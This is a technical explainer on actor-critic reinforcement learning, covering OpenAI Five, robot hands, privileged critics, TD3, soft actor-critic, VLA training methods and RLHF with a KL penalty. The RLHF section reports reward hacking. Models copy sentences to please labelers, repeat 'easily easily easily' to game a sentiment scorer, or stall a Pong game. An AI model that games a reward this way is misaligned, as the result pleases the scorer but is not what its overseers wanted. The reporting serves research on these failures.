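Here ρ<sub>i</sub> is the reward hero i earned, $\bar\rho$ is the team's average, and τ is a setting called team spirit. Suppose one hero earns 1 point and the other four earn nothing. With τ = 0.3, that hero receives 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76 and each teammate receives 0.06. With τ = 1, all five receive 0.2. Training began with τ = 0.3, because a hero learns basic skills faster when its reward depends less on what its teammates do. It ended with τ = 1, because the aim is for the team to win.

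The extra rewards helped a lot but were not strictly necessary. In a small experiment, a version rewarded only for the final result still learned to beat a hand-written bot consistently. It needed far more data than the version with the extra rewards, and it played the early part of the game worse.

### How the critic handles a long game

Berner and colleagues express the discount γ as a time horizon,

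$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma}$$

where T is the 0.133 seconds between actions. A γ of 0.9993 gives a horizon of about three minutes. They lengthened the horizon from 60 seconds to 840 over the course of training. When they took a skilled version and continued training it with different horizons, longer ones gave better play, up to the longest they tried, at 6 to 12 minutes.

GAE has a much shorter horizon. With λ = 0.95, the weight on later TD errors falls to about a third after 20 steps, which is less than three seconds of play. If a good decision wins the game ten minutes later, the actor therefore learns about it mainly through an immediate rise in the critic's prediction. This requires the critic to have learned from other games that such positions tend to end well.

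Bootstrapping also let the system learn from unfinished games. A game could take up to two hours to simulate, and in an early design the machines playing the games sent their data only at the end. By then the policy had gone through thousands of updates, and the gradients computed from the old data were "often useless or destructive". In the final design the machines sent data every 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play, and the system used the critic's prediction in place of the rewards from the rest of the game.

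OpenAI Five learned much faster from fresh data. The system published a new version of its parameters every 32 gradient steps, and training slowed significantly when the data came from parameters about eight versions old. Using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the system from ever playing competently. PPO normally makes several passes over each batch, but OpenAI Five was designed to make about one. This was practical because, at its peak, the system had 1,536 GPUs computing updates from batches of almost three million time steps. In 80% of training games the latest policy played itself, and in the rest it played older versions.

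### Results in Dota 2

On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, including 3,140 that counted as wins because the humans abandoned them. Without those, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once.

The training run lasted ten months because the game, the inputs and the network kept changing. The team modified the trained network more than twenty times, a process they called surgery, to avoid starting again after each change. Afterwards they trained a new network from scratch with the final game, inputs and network design. This second run took two months and about a fifth of the computation, and the new network won over 98% of its games against the version that had beaten OG.

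OpenAI Five also had an output that predicted its chance of winning, which the team trained in much the same way as the critic. The target was the game's result if the segment ended with the game, and otherwise the network's own prediction at the end of the segment. The team used these predictions to choose heroes in real matches. A program looked up the estimated chance of winning for each of 4.9 million possible line-ups and picked the hero whose worst-case chance was highest. The critic itself played no part in choosing actions during the game.

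### The same system on a robot hand

The robot is a Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers and 24 joints that motors move by pulling on tendons. Andrychowicz and colleagues placed a block on its palm, and the hand had to turn the block to a target orientation. Once the block was within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the target, the system set a new target. On the physical hand, a trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target, or reached 50 targets.

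The actor receives the positions of the five fingertips, the position of the block, and the rotation still needed. Motion-capture cameras track the fingertips. The block is tracked either by the same system or by three ordinary cameras and a separate vision network. The team did not give the actor readings from the hand's built-in touch and joint sensors because the sensors' errors would have been hard to simulate. About 12 times a second, the actor chooses one of 11 options for how far to move each of 20 joint controls from its current position. The reward at each step is the reduction in the angle to the target, plus 5 for reaching it and minus 20 for dropping the block.

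In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) kept the same hand, actions and rewards but used a larger network. A Rubik's Cube takes far more precision to handle than a block because its moving parts can jam. Existing software worked out the moves to solve the puzzle, and the actor carried them out by flipping the whole cube in the hand's fingers and rotating the top face.

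| | OpenAI Five | Block (2018) | Rubik's cube (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm and training system | PPO on Rapid | PPO on Rapid | PPO on Rapid |
| Time between actions | 0.13 seconds | 0.08 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| LSTM size | 4,096 units | 512 units | 1,024 units |
| Actor and critic | One body, two heads | Separate networks | Separate networks with some shared input layers |
| Critic's inputs | Same as the actor's | Exact values from the simulator | The actor's inputs plus exact values |
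| GPUs computing updates | Up to 1,536 | 8 | 64 |
| Simulated experience | About 40,000 years | About 100 years | About 13,000 years |

OpenAI Five and the block-turning hand also used the same λ (0.95) and clipping limit (0.2). The hand used a discount of 0.998, which by the same formula gives a horizon of 40 seconds, long enough to turn the block several times. The largest change to the learning design was making the critic a separate network with its own inputs.

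### Training in many slightly wrong simulations

The hand learned entirely in simulation, where the physics is only roughly right. The simulator treated contacts as rigid, for example, but real fingertips are rubbery. Andrychowicz and colleagues dealt with this through domain randomization, which means changing the simulation from one attempt to the next. They varied the block's size by up to 5% and its mass by up to half, changed the friction and gravity, delayed some actions, added noise to the sensor readings, and sometimes pushed the block with small random forces. A policy that works in all of these simulations has a better chance of working in reality.

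They tested this by leaving out one group of changes at a time, then running each policy ten times on the physical hand with motion capture.

| Training simulation | Median targets reached | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| All randomizations | 13 | 18.8 |
| No sensor noise | 8.5 | 15.1 |
| No variation in physics | 2 | 3.5 |
| No delays, random forces or similar effects | 2 | 3.5 |
| No randomization | 0 | 1.1 |

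The ten trials of the best policy ranged from 1 target to the maximum of 50, so the difference between 13 and 8.5 could easily be luck. The drop to 2 or 0 is hard to explain that way. The fully randomized policy had a median of 50 in simulation, so a large gap remained between simulation and the real hand. When cameras instead of motion capture tracked the block, the median was 11.5. An eight-sided prism was harder, with a median of 5, and the team never got more than a few rotations in a row with a ball.

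Randomizing the simulation increased the simulated experience needed to reach the same level of performance from about 3 years to about 100. It also made memory more important, because the actor has to find out during each attempt how heavy or slippery the block is. Policies without an LSTM reached medians of only 3 to 3.5 on the physical hand.

For the cube, Akkaya and colleagues automated the choice of ranges. Training starts in a single simulation that matches measurements of the real hand. The algorithm regularly sets one property, such as friction, to the edge of its current range and checks how well the policy performs. The range widens if the policy does well and narrows if it does badly. On the block task, a policy trained this way for about 14 days reached a median of 11.5 targets on the real hand, while one trained for the same time with the manually chosen ranges from 2018 reached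 1. The hardware had changed since 2018, and the old ranges no longer suited it. The original 2018 policy now reached a median of only 2.

The best cube policy trained for several months. To test it, the team started with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which is equivalent to solving it and easier to set up. The full sequence required 43 successful flips and rotations. In ten trials using a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angles of its faces, the hand got at least halfway six times and finished twice. With cameras alone, it got halfway in two of ten trials and never finished.

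The actor seemed to adapt during a trial. Across 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip in each took about 5.6 seconds on average, and flips eventually took about 4 seconds. When the researchers erased the LSTM's memory partway through a trial, the flips slowed down and then sped up again.

### A critic with more information than the actor

On the physical hand, the actor has to work from noisy measurements. The critic is needed only during training, so it can use anything the simulator can supply. A critic with this extra information is called a privileged critic, and the arrangement is called an asymmetric actor-critic. In 2018 the critic received exact positions, joint angles and velocities, as well as the speed and spin of the block. In 2019 it received every position and velocity in the simulation. It did not receive contact forces in either year.

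For example, suppose the block is equally likely to be at rest or sliding, and the actor's measurements don't reveal which. The actor chooses a firm or a gentle grip with equal probability. A critic with the same information as the actor can only predict the average return of 6, while a privileged critic can predict 9 when the block is at rest and 3 when it is sliding.

| Block | Grip | Return | Advantage, ordinary critic | Advantage, privileged critic |
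|---|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | Firm | 10 | +4 | +1 |
| At rest | Gentle | 8 | +2 | −1 |
| Sliding | Firm | 4 | −2 | +1 |
| Sliding | Gentle | 2 | −4 | −1 |

The average advantage of a firm grip is +1 with either critic, so both push the actor in the same direction. But with the ordinary critic, the individual advantages mostly reflect whether the block was sliding, which the actor's choice did not affect, and the privileged critic removes that noise.

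This works for the same reason that any baseline works. Write h for everything the actor has observed so far and z for the critic's extra information. The baseline adds nothing to the average gradient,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)\;b(h,z)\,\middle|\,h\right]=0$$

provided that z is independent of the action a once h is known. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *LE CRITIQUE*, give this condition in a study of language models, where the extra information can be a reference answer. The current speed of the block meets it, because the actor samples its action using h alone. Information about what happens after the action does not. If the critic knew how the attempt would end, it could predict every return exactly, and all the advantages would be zero.

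At λ = 1, the critic is guaranteed to cause no bias, however inaccurate it is. At lower values of λ, as with an ordinary critic, this is guaranteed only if the critic is perfect.

A critic that receives only the true state cannot always be perfect in this sense. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) analyses this design. An actor with a memory may behave differently in two identical situations. For example, an actor that has handled a slippery block for a minute may do better than one that has just picked it up, even if the block and fingers are in the same position. A critic that receives only the positions has to give both the same value. Giving the critic the actor's observations as well as the true state avoids this problem.

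OpenAI trained its robot hand with λ = 0.95 in 2018, so the gradient was not guaranteed to be unbiased. The critic had its own LSTM and could retain information about earlier states, but it never received the noisy readings that the actor acted on. The 2019 critic received all of the actor's inputs along with the exact values, which removes this source of bias. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested randomization and memory but not the critic's inputs, so their results don't show how much the privileged critic contributed.

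### Tests with a robot arm

The hand projects took the idea from *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017), in which Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues did test it. Their actor received an image with depth information from a camera, while the critic received the exact positions and velocities of the robot and the block. They trained in simulation with randomized textures, lighting and camera positions, then ran the actor on a real robot arm with no further training.

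They used an off-policy method called DDPG, in which the actor outputs an action directly and a Q critic scores it. Training changes the actor's output to raise the critic's score. The critic supplies the actor's entire learning signal, so the argument about baselines doesn't apply here. They also used hindsight experience replay, which stores each attempt a second time as if the result it reached had been the goal. An arm that pushes a block to the wrong place can still learn from that attempt how to push a block there.

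| Training method | Picking up a block | Pushing it forward | Moving it to a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged critic with hindsight replay | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Critic limited to images, with hindsight replay | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Privileged critic without hindsight replay | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Imitating an expert that had the exact state | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

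Five attempts per task is a small test, but 15 successes against none is a clear difference. The privileged critic was not enough by itself, since the arm also failed every time without hindsight replay or without randomized images. Imitation had another disadvantage because the expert could base its actions on information the actor did not have, and the actor could not reproduce those actions. A privileged critic avoids this problem because it only scores what the actor does.

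*Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* argues that these experiments do not really test hidden information, because the camera had an almost complete view of the workspace and the image contained nearly everything the critic received. On this reading, the critic did better because a short list of coordinates is much easier to learn from than an image. That is still a good reason to give the critic coordinates, but the benefit is different from that in the sliding block example.

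### AlphaStar's view of the opponent

A game is a clearer example because the designers can give the critic information that the player cannot have. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, first learned from human games and then improved by actor-critic learning against a league of other versions of itself. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three playable races and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players.

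Each player in StarCraft sees only part of the map. During training, AlphaStar's critic received both players' observations, while the actor received only its own side's. Vinyals and colleagues compared this critic with one that could not see the opponent's side, keeping everything else the same, and found that the extra information helped. Berner and colleagues cite this improvement and suggest trying the same method in Dota 2, where OpenAI Five's critic had only the information available to its own team.

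AlphaStar's critic was also larger than its policy. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a study of a similar StarCraft program, puts the policy at 55 million parameters and the critic at 84 million. More than half of the parameters DeepMind trained were therefore not needed during a match.

### Hands and walking robots in 2025 and 2026

Training a robot in simulation now takes much less hardware. The block-turning hand needed 6,144 processor cores to run its simulations. *DexMimicAnything* (2026), which trains hands to copy human demonstrations, runs 16,384 simulations at once on a single GPU. It still randomizes friction and sensor noise, and it uses separate actor and critic networks, with an additional layer in the critic. Turning a cube is still a standard test. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) trains a different robot hand to do it with automatic domain randomization, and its best method averaged 12.3 successful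 turns in a row after two billion frames of training.

For walking robots, PPO with thousands of parallel simulations became the usual approach after Nikita Rudin and colleagues published *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* in 2021. In 20 minutes on one GPU, they trained a four-legged robot to cross uneven ground. Work on humanoids has largely used the same approach, often with a privileged critic. In *ASAP* (2025), Tairan He and colleagues used PPO to teach a humanoid robot athletic movements such as jumps and kicks. The critic received the body's true velocity and the global positions of the movement the robot was meant to copy, while the actor received only data from the robot's own body sensors and a signal marking how far through the movement the robot was.

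Off-policy methods have recently become a serious alternative. In 2025, Younggyo Seo and colleagues introduced FastTD3, a descendant of the DDPG method that Pinto and colleagues used. It combines parallel simulation with very large batches and a critic that predicts a range of possible returns instead of their average. It learned various simulated humanoid tasks in under three hours on one GPU. Later that year, Seo and colleagues used FastTD3 and a related method, FastSAC, to train humanoids to walk in 15 minutes on one consumer GPU. They trained the policies in simulation with rough ground and random pushes, then ran them on real robots.

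## Robots that learn on real hardware

The robots described so far learned in simulation, where thousands of copies can practise at once and a failed attempt does almost no harm. A physical robot makes one attempt at a time. It wears out, can break when it falls, and often needs a person to put everything back before the next try.

These costs favour off-policy methods, which can reuse old attempts that PPO would discard. Most of them use a Q critic.

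### One update with a Q critic

The system records each step as a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′, and adds it to the replay buffer, a large store of past experience. Each update starts with a random batch of steps from the buffer. Some of these steps may come from a much older policy, or from a person steering the robot by remote control.

For each step in the batch, the system computes a target value:

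$$y = r + \gamma\,Q'\big(s', \pi'(s')\big)$$

The reward and the next state come from the record, but a recent copy of the actor supplies the next action. Old data stay useful because the outcome of action a in state s does not depend on which policy chose a, and the target estimates the reward the present policy would collect from the next state onwards. Q′ and π′ are target networks, copies of the critic and the actor that move a small fraction of the way towards the current versions after each update. Without them, every change to the critic would immediately shift its own target.

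The critic then reduces the squared error between Q(s, a) and y, just as a V critic does with its own target.

Finally, the actor moves towards actions that the critic scores more highly. The critic is a neural network, so calculus gives the direction in which a small change to the action would raise its score. The chain rule converts that direction into a change in the actor's parameters θ:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\theta(s)}\;\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\right]$$

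Suppose the action a is a grip force between 0 and 1, the actor currently outputs 0.2, and the critic's score is −(a − 0.6)². The slope at 0.2 is 0.8, so the update increases the force. Further updates move it towards 0.6, even if the robot has never gripped that hard.

PPO's critic only helps to grade actions already taken, so the robot would have to try a firmer grip before PPO could learn from it. Without that trial, the actor has to rely on the critic's scores for untried actions, which may not be based on any data.

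### Overestimation and twin critics

Suppose three actions are all worth 0, but the critic scores them −0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. The errors average about 0.07, but training draws the actor to the third action, which the critic overestimates most. Bootstrapping then spreads the error to earlier steps. If another state leads to this one with no reward and γ is 0.99, the earlier step's target is 0.297 instead of 0.

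Errors in a baseline average out, but a Q critic's errors differ between actions, and the actor's update shifts the policy toward actions the critic overestimates.

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that under some basic assumptions this kind of actor update causes overestimation. They also measured it in DDPG, the method behind Pinto's robot arm. On two simulated walking and hopping tasks, the critic's average prediction over 10,000 states was clearly higher than the returns the policy earned.

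Their remedy, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower prediction in the target:

$$y = r + \gamma \min\big(Q'_1(s',a'),\,Q'_2(s',a')\big)$$

Suppose a second critic scores the same three actions 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1. The actor still favors the third action because of the first critic's score, but the target uses the lower score, −0.1, instead of 0.3. TD3 also updates the actor less often than the critics, which gives the critics' errors time to shrink. It adds a little noise to the next action so that the target does not depend on one narrow peak in the scores.

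Taking the minimum of the two critics' predictions can make the estimate too low. Fujimoto and colleagues preferred that error because the actor avoids underrated actions, so their low scores spread less. But the robot may also miss good actions, and later work such as *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) tried to reduce the underestimation. Both critics can still overrate the same action because they learn from the same buffer and the same targets.

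### Soft actor-critic

The actor in DDPG and TD3 outputs a single action for each state, so the engineers have to add noise to make the robot explore. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, made exploration part of the goal. Their actor outputs a range of actions with probabilities, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

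The entropy H measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability across actions, and the temperature α sets how much weight entropy gets relative to the reward. For fixed scores Q, the ideal policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α). If two actions score 1.0 and 0.8, a temperature of 0.2 gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%, while a temperature of 0.05 gives them 98% and 2%. The policy therefore keeps trying actions that look nearly as good as the best one but rarely tries those that look much worse.

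The right temperature depends on the size of the rewards, which varies between tasks and during training. A longer paper from the same year, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), set a target for the average entropy and let the algorithm adjust the temperature α to meet it. It also adopted twin critics.

The team tested this version on real machines with no simulation beforehand. A small four-legged robot called Minitaur learned to walk in about two hours, over roughly 400 attempts. It had practised only on flat ground, but it could also handle a slope, push through wooden blocks and step down stairs. A three-fingered hand took 20 hours to learn to turn a valve using camera images, and 3 hours when it was given the valve's position. An earlier study using PPO took 7.4 hours with the position given. The 3-hour and 7.4-hour results come from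 separate projects, so the comparison is only rough evidence that the off-policy method learns faster.

### RL Token: a small actor-critic on a large model

Minitaur began with no skills, but many newer robots begin with a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. A VLA learns mostly by imitating human demonstrations. It can attempt many tasks, but it is often slow and hesitant when a task needs millimetre precision.

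In April 2026 the robotics company Physical Intelligence published a way to practise just those moments. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) froze π<sub>0.6</sub>, a VLA with about 5 billion parameters, and trained a small actor and critic beside it. On three of their four tasks, the actor and critic each had two layers of 256 units.

The VLA's internal activity contains useful information about the scene, but it is much too large to serve as the state for a small network trained on a few hours of data. The team therefore trained an encoder to compress it into one vector, the RL token. A decoder reconstructs the original activity from that vector, so the encoder must preserve as much information as it can. The actor and critic receive the token and measurements of the robot's own position.

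The VLA proposes one second of movement, divided into 50 steps. The actor takes the first ten steps and outputs its own version as 140 numbers. The critic scores all ten steps as one action, so its target includes ten steps of reward before it bootstraps. The hard part of a task lasts 250 to 1,000 steps, and the only reward is a 1 from a human operator when the robot succeeds. Grouping the steps reduces this to between 25 and 100 decisions, so the reward has far fewer steps to propagate back through.

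The critic's learning rule follows TD3, including the twin critics. The actor minimises

$$L = -Q(x,a) + \beta\,\lVert a - \tilde a\rVert^2$$

where x is the compressed state and ã is the VLA's proposal. The first term pushes the actor towards actions with high scores, and the second pulls it back towards the proposal. If the score rises with a constant slope g, the two balance at a distance of g/2β from the proposal, so doubling β halves how far the actor strays. The pull also limits the harm from an overrated action, because the actor cannot go far to reach it. Chat models have a similar restraint in the KL penalty.

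The actor could satisfy the second term perfectly by copying the proposal, so the team blanked out the proposal in half of the actor's training inputs. The replay buffer held attempts by the VLA and the actor, along with corrections from human operators. During practice, an operator also decided when to hand control from the VLA to the small actor.

The four tasks were driving a small screw with an electric screwdriver, fastening a zip tie, plugging in an Ethernet cable and plugging in a charger. After 1 to 10 hours of human demonstrations for each task, the actor and critic learned from 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data. The robot completed the hardest part of a task up to three times as fast, and success on the screw task rose from 20% to 65%. The VLA was already reliable with the charger and the Ethernet cable, so those tasks improved mainly in speed.

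Half of the trained robot's Ethernet insertions were faster than every human demonstration. The original VLA tended to approach the port, back away and try again. The new actor pushed the plug straight in. If the plug caught, the actor wiggled it while still pushing, which no demonstrator had done.

Xu and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time on the Ethernet task. Performance fell most when they removed the pull towards the VLA's proposal. Replacing the RL token with a standard image encoder halved the rate of successful insertions. Two rival methods that chose one step at a time failed to learn the task. One of them, HIL-SERL, had originally worked at 10 steps per second within a restricted space, so the conditions here were harder than those it was built for.

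Practice of this kind needs a starting policy that sometimes succeeds. In *TwinRL* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a robot learned to insert a block from demonstrations in one part of its workspace, then practised alone in another part, where it started with a 0% success rate. After about two hours, it still could not earn rewards consistently. The team then built a digital copy of the scene from smartphone video, let the robot practise there, and put those attempts into the replay buffer before real practice began. With this method, the robot reached nearly 100% success after about 20 minutes of real practice, averaged over four tasks.

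### RECAP: training the large model on labels

Five months before RL Token, Physical Intelligence used a critic to retrain an entire VLA with a method called RECAP, described in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). RECAP had to solve a problem with PPO, which compares an action's probability under the old and new policies. That probability is hard to compute for this VLA because the model generates movements by flow matching, which turns random noise into an action over several steps.

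RECAP uses a V critic, a separate and smaller model that also takes in the camera images and the instruction. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a failed attempt ends with a large penalty, so the value of a state on the way to success is minus the number of steps left, as in AlphaProof. The critic learns from the returns that followed, without bootstrapping. Amin and colleagues accept that an off-policy Q critic would be better in principle, but they found this one simple and very reliable.

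Each recorded action then gets an advantage computed from the critic's predictions. Suppose the critic predicts that 100 steps remain, and 50 steps later it predicts that 30 remain. The advantage is −50 − 30 + 100 = 20, because the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the later prediction is 70, the advantage is −20.

RECAP turns this number into text. If the advantage is above a threshold for the task, the VLA's input includes the words "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". RECAP labels corrections by human experts as positive, whatever the critic predicts. The VLA learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, given their labels. When the VLA controls the robot, the label is always positive.

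The robots then practised, and the team retrained both models on the larger dataset. On folding varied laundry and making espresso, this more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position that often led to mistakes. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no human corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

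On folding T-shirts and shorts, RECAP achieved far more successes per hour than PPO or advantage-weighted regression, which imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those with high advantages. All three used the same data, most of which came from other policies. The comparison fairly tests how well each method uses stored data, but it doesn't show how well PPO performs with the fresh data it is designed for. Researchers still use advantage weighting. *PF-RL* (Qing, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train a VLA on real robots, with advantages from a different kind of progress model, and reports gains over ordinary imitation.

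| | RL Token | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Networks that change during practice | A small actor and two critics | The whole VLA and its critic |
| Type of critic | Q | V |
| Critic's target | Ten steps of reward plus a later prediction | The observed return |
| What the actor learns from | The slope of the critic's score | A positive or negative label |
| When learning happens | Continuously during practice | After each batch of several hundred attempts |
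| Part of the task | The hardest 5 to 20 seconds | The whole task |

The two methods suit different jobs, and their results come from different tasks, so the numbers do not show which is better. Both use the critic only during training.

### Critics that choose actions at run time

A critic can also help while the robot is working. *RynnValue* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's DAMO Academy, trained a general value model on more than 7,000 hours of robot, simulation and human video. The model uses images and an instruction to predict how many seconds remain until the task is complete. Its training targets come from the recordings' timestamps, so nobody has to score the videos by hand.

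A model trained this way can use frame order as a shortcut, since later frames in a clip are closer to the end. The team prevented this by shuffling frames and sampling them at irregular intervals. On a test of ranking good and bad attempts, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no better than chance, the full model scored 0.704, compared with 0.159 without shuffling.

A separate robot model proposes four short sequences of movements and generates a video of what each would lead to. RynnValue estimates the time left to finish the task at the start and end of each video, and the robot carries out the sequence with the largest reduction. If the estimate is 12 seconds at the start and 11.6, 11.2, 12.3 and 11.8 at the ends of the four videos, the robot picks the second sequence. AlphaZero also uses a V critic to compare actions by their results, but it works out those results from exact rules,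 while this robot relies on generated video and looks only half a second ahead.

With neither model retrained, average success on serving a steak and placing bread in a basket rose from 67.5% to 80.0%. At 20 trials per task, that is 32 successes instead of 27, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing among four candidate sequences takes about 1.44 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds for the robot model alone. Each sequence lasts only 0.53 seconds, so the robot has to pause between movements.

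RynnValue is a critic in a looser sense than the others, because it estimates how long the recorded demonstrators would need to finish, not how well the current policy will do. Huang and colleagues also used its predictions as extra rewards to train an ordinary critic. Across four tasks, policies trained this way on stored data succeeded 82.5% of the time, compared with 63.8% for policies trained with rewards from Robometer, an earlier progress model.

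Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies*, instead used a Q critic trained on the robot's own task. They were addressing delay, since a rolling ball or other moving object is somewhere else by the time a large VLA has computed a movement. In their system, the VLA proposes several movements in advance, and a small actor adjusts them using the latest camera images. The critic scores the original and adjusted versions, and the robot carries out the one with the highest score. The critic also trains the small actor.

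Choosing the candidate with the highest score again favours actions that the critic overrates, but limiting the size of each adjustment to a fixed amount keeps the candidates close to what the VLA proposed. With at most 10 minutes of robot data per task, average success on four fast-moving tasks, including balancing a ball and catching a block on a turntable, rose from 42% to 97%. Part of that gain came from dealing with the delay, since a standard correction for it raised the VLA's success to 60% without any reinforcement learning.

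## Chat models: InstructGPT and learning from human preferences

Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer, so chat models learn from those preferences. Success is easier to check in Go, where a computer can work out who won, and in a robot task such as driving in a screw, where an operator can see the result. Researchers first tried learning from preferences on video games and simulated robots.

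### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained programs to play seven Atari games and control eight simulated robots without ever showing them the score. Instead, a person watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the clip in which better things happened. A separate network, the reward predictor, learned from these choices to give every step a number. If R<sub>1</sub> and R<sub>2</sub> are its totals for two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

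$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

If two options have equal totals, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. An option that leads by 1 has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made more probable. Elo ratings work in a similar way.

The rest of the method was ordinary reinforcement learning. The Atari players used A2C, an actor-critic method that updates after every five steps of play, and the robots used TRPO, the forerunner of PPO. The team kept settings that had worked with real scores and adjusted only TRPO's bonus for varied actions. The critic predicted future totals of the learned reward instead of the real one.

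With 700 human comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari results, with 5,500 comparisons per game, were more mixed. The program never got past the first level of Qbert. In the driving game Enduro it beat a similar actor-critic program trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. Each result with human feedback came from a single run, so small differences mean little. The method also worked for backflips, which had no existing score. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do them from 900 comparisons, made in under an hour.

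When the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward predictor was trained only on clumsy early play. In Pong, this sometimes produced a program that avoided losing points but never scored, so the rallies went on forever. The predictor gave this behaviour a high reward, although a person would not have rated it highly.

### Writing as a sequence of actions

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the reply so far, the action is the next token, and a finished reply is one rollout. The policy is the model's probabilities for the next token. GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, chooses among 50,257 tokens at each step, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 362 moves. The next state is fully determined by the current state and the action, because it is just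 the existing text with the chosen token added.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied Christiano's method to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Labelers picked the best of four continuations of a passage. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and PPO trained the language model to write continuations that the reward model scored highly. About 5,000 choices were enough to change the language model's style. Labelers preferred the fine-tuned model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerful text and 86% of the time for vivid description.

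Summarization went less well. After 60,000 labels, the model became what the team called a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences 71% of the time when summarizing Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones, by 96% to 4% on Reddit posts. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and labelers can judge accuracy quickly by checking for it. The reward model had learned the labelers' preferences, which differed somewhat from what the researchers wanted.

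In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues tried to fix this by training the labelers more carefully and collecting comparisons in large batches. Labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. Labelers preferred the summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit authors' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. Some of the improvement came from longer summaries, but the team's 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65% of comparisons after a correction for length.

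### The KL penalty

Both summarization projects subtracted a cost from the reward model's score. If x is the prompt, y the reply and r the score, the actor's total reward is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here π is the actor and π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model made before reinforcement learning. The logarithm, averaged over the actor's replies, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the actor's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is never negative, and it is zero if the probabilities are identical. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for moving away.

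Ziegler and colleagues give the policy that this reward favours if training succeeds completely:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model gives a plain reply 90% of the time and a warm one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, the best policy gives the warm reply 45% of the time. With β = 0.2, it does so 94% of the time. Soft actor-critic uses the same exponential weighting but starts from an even spread over all actions. Here the starting point is the reference model, which already writes fluent English, so a reply it would almost never write needs a very high score to become likely.

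Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model without the penalty, using a program that rates how positive a text sounds as the reward. The model wrote strings like "easily easily easily", which the program apparently rated as very positive. Another time, a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty while the researchers were asleep. Labelers had been giving sexually explicit text very low ratings, so by morning the model wrote only sexually explicit text. The text was coherent, rather than the gibberish the team had expected from a reversed reward, because the bug had also reversed the penalty.

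PPO's clipping restrains how much the actor changes in each round of updates, but these changes can add up over many rounds. The KL penalty increases as the actor moves further from its starting point, so it also discourages this accumulated change.

### InstructGPT and its four networks

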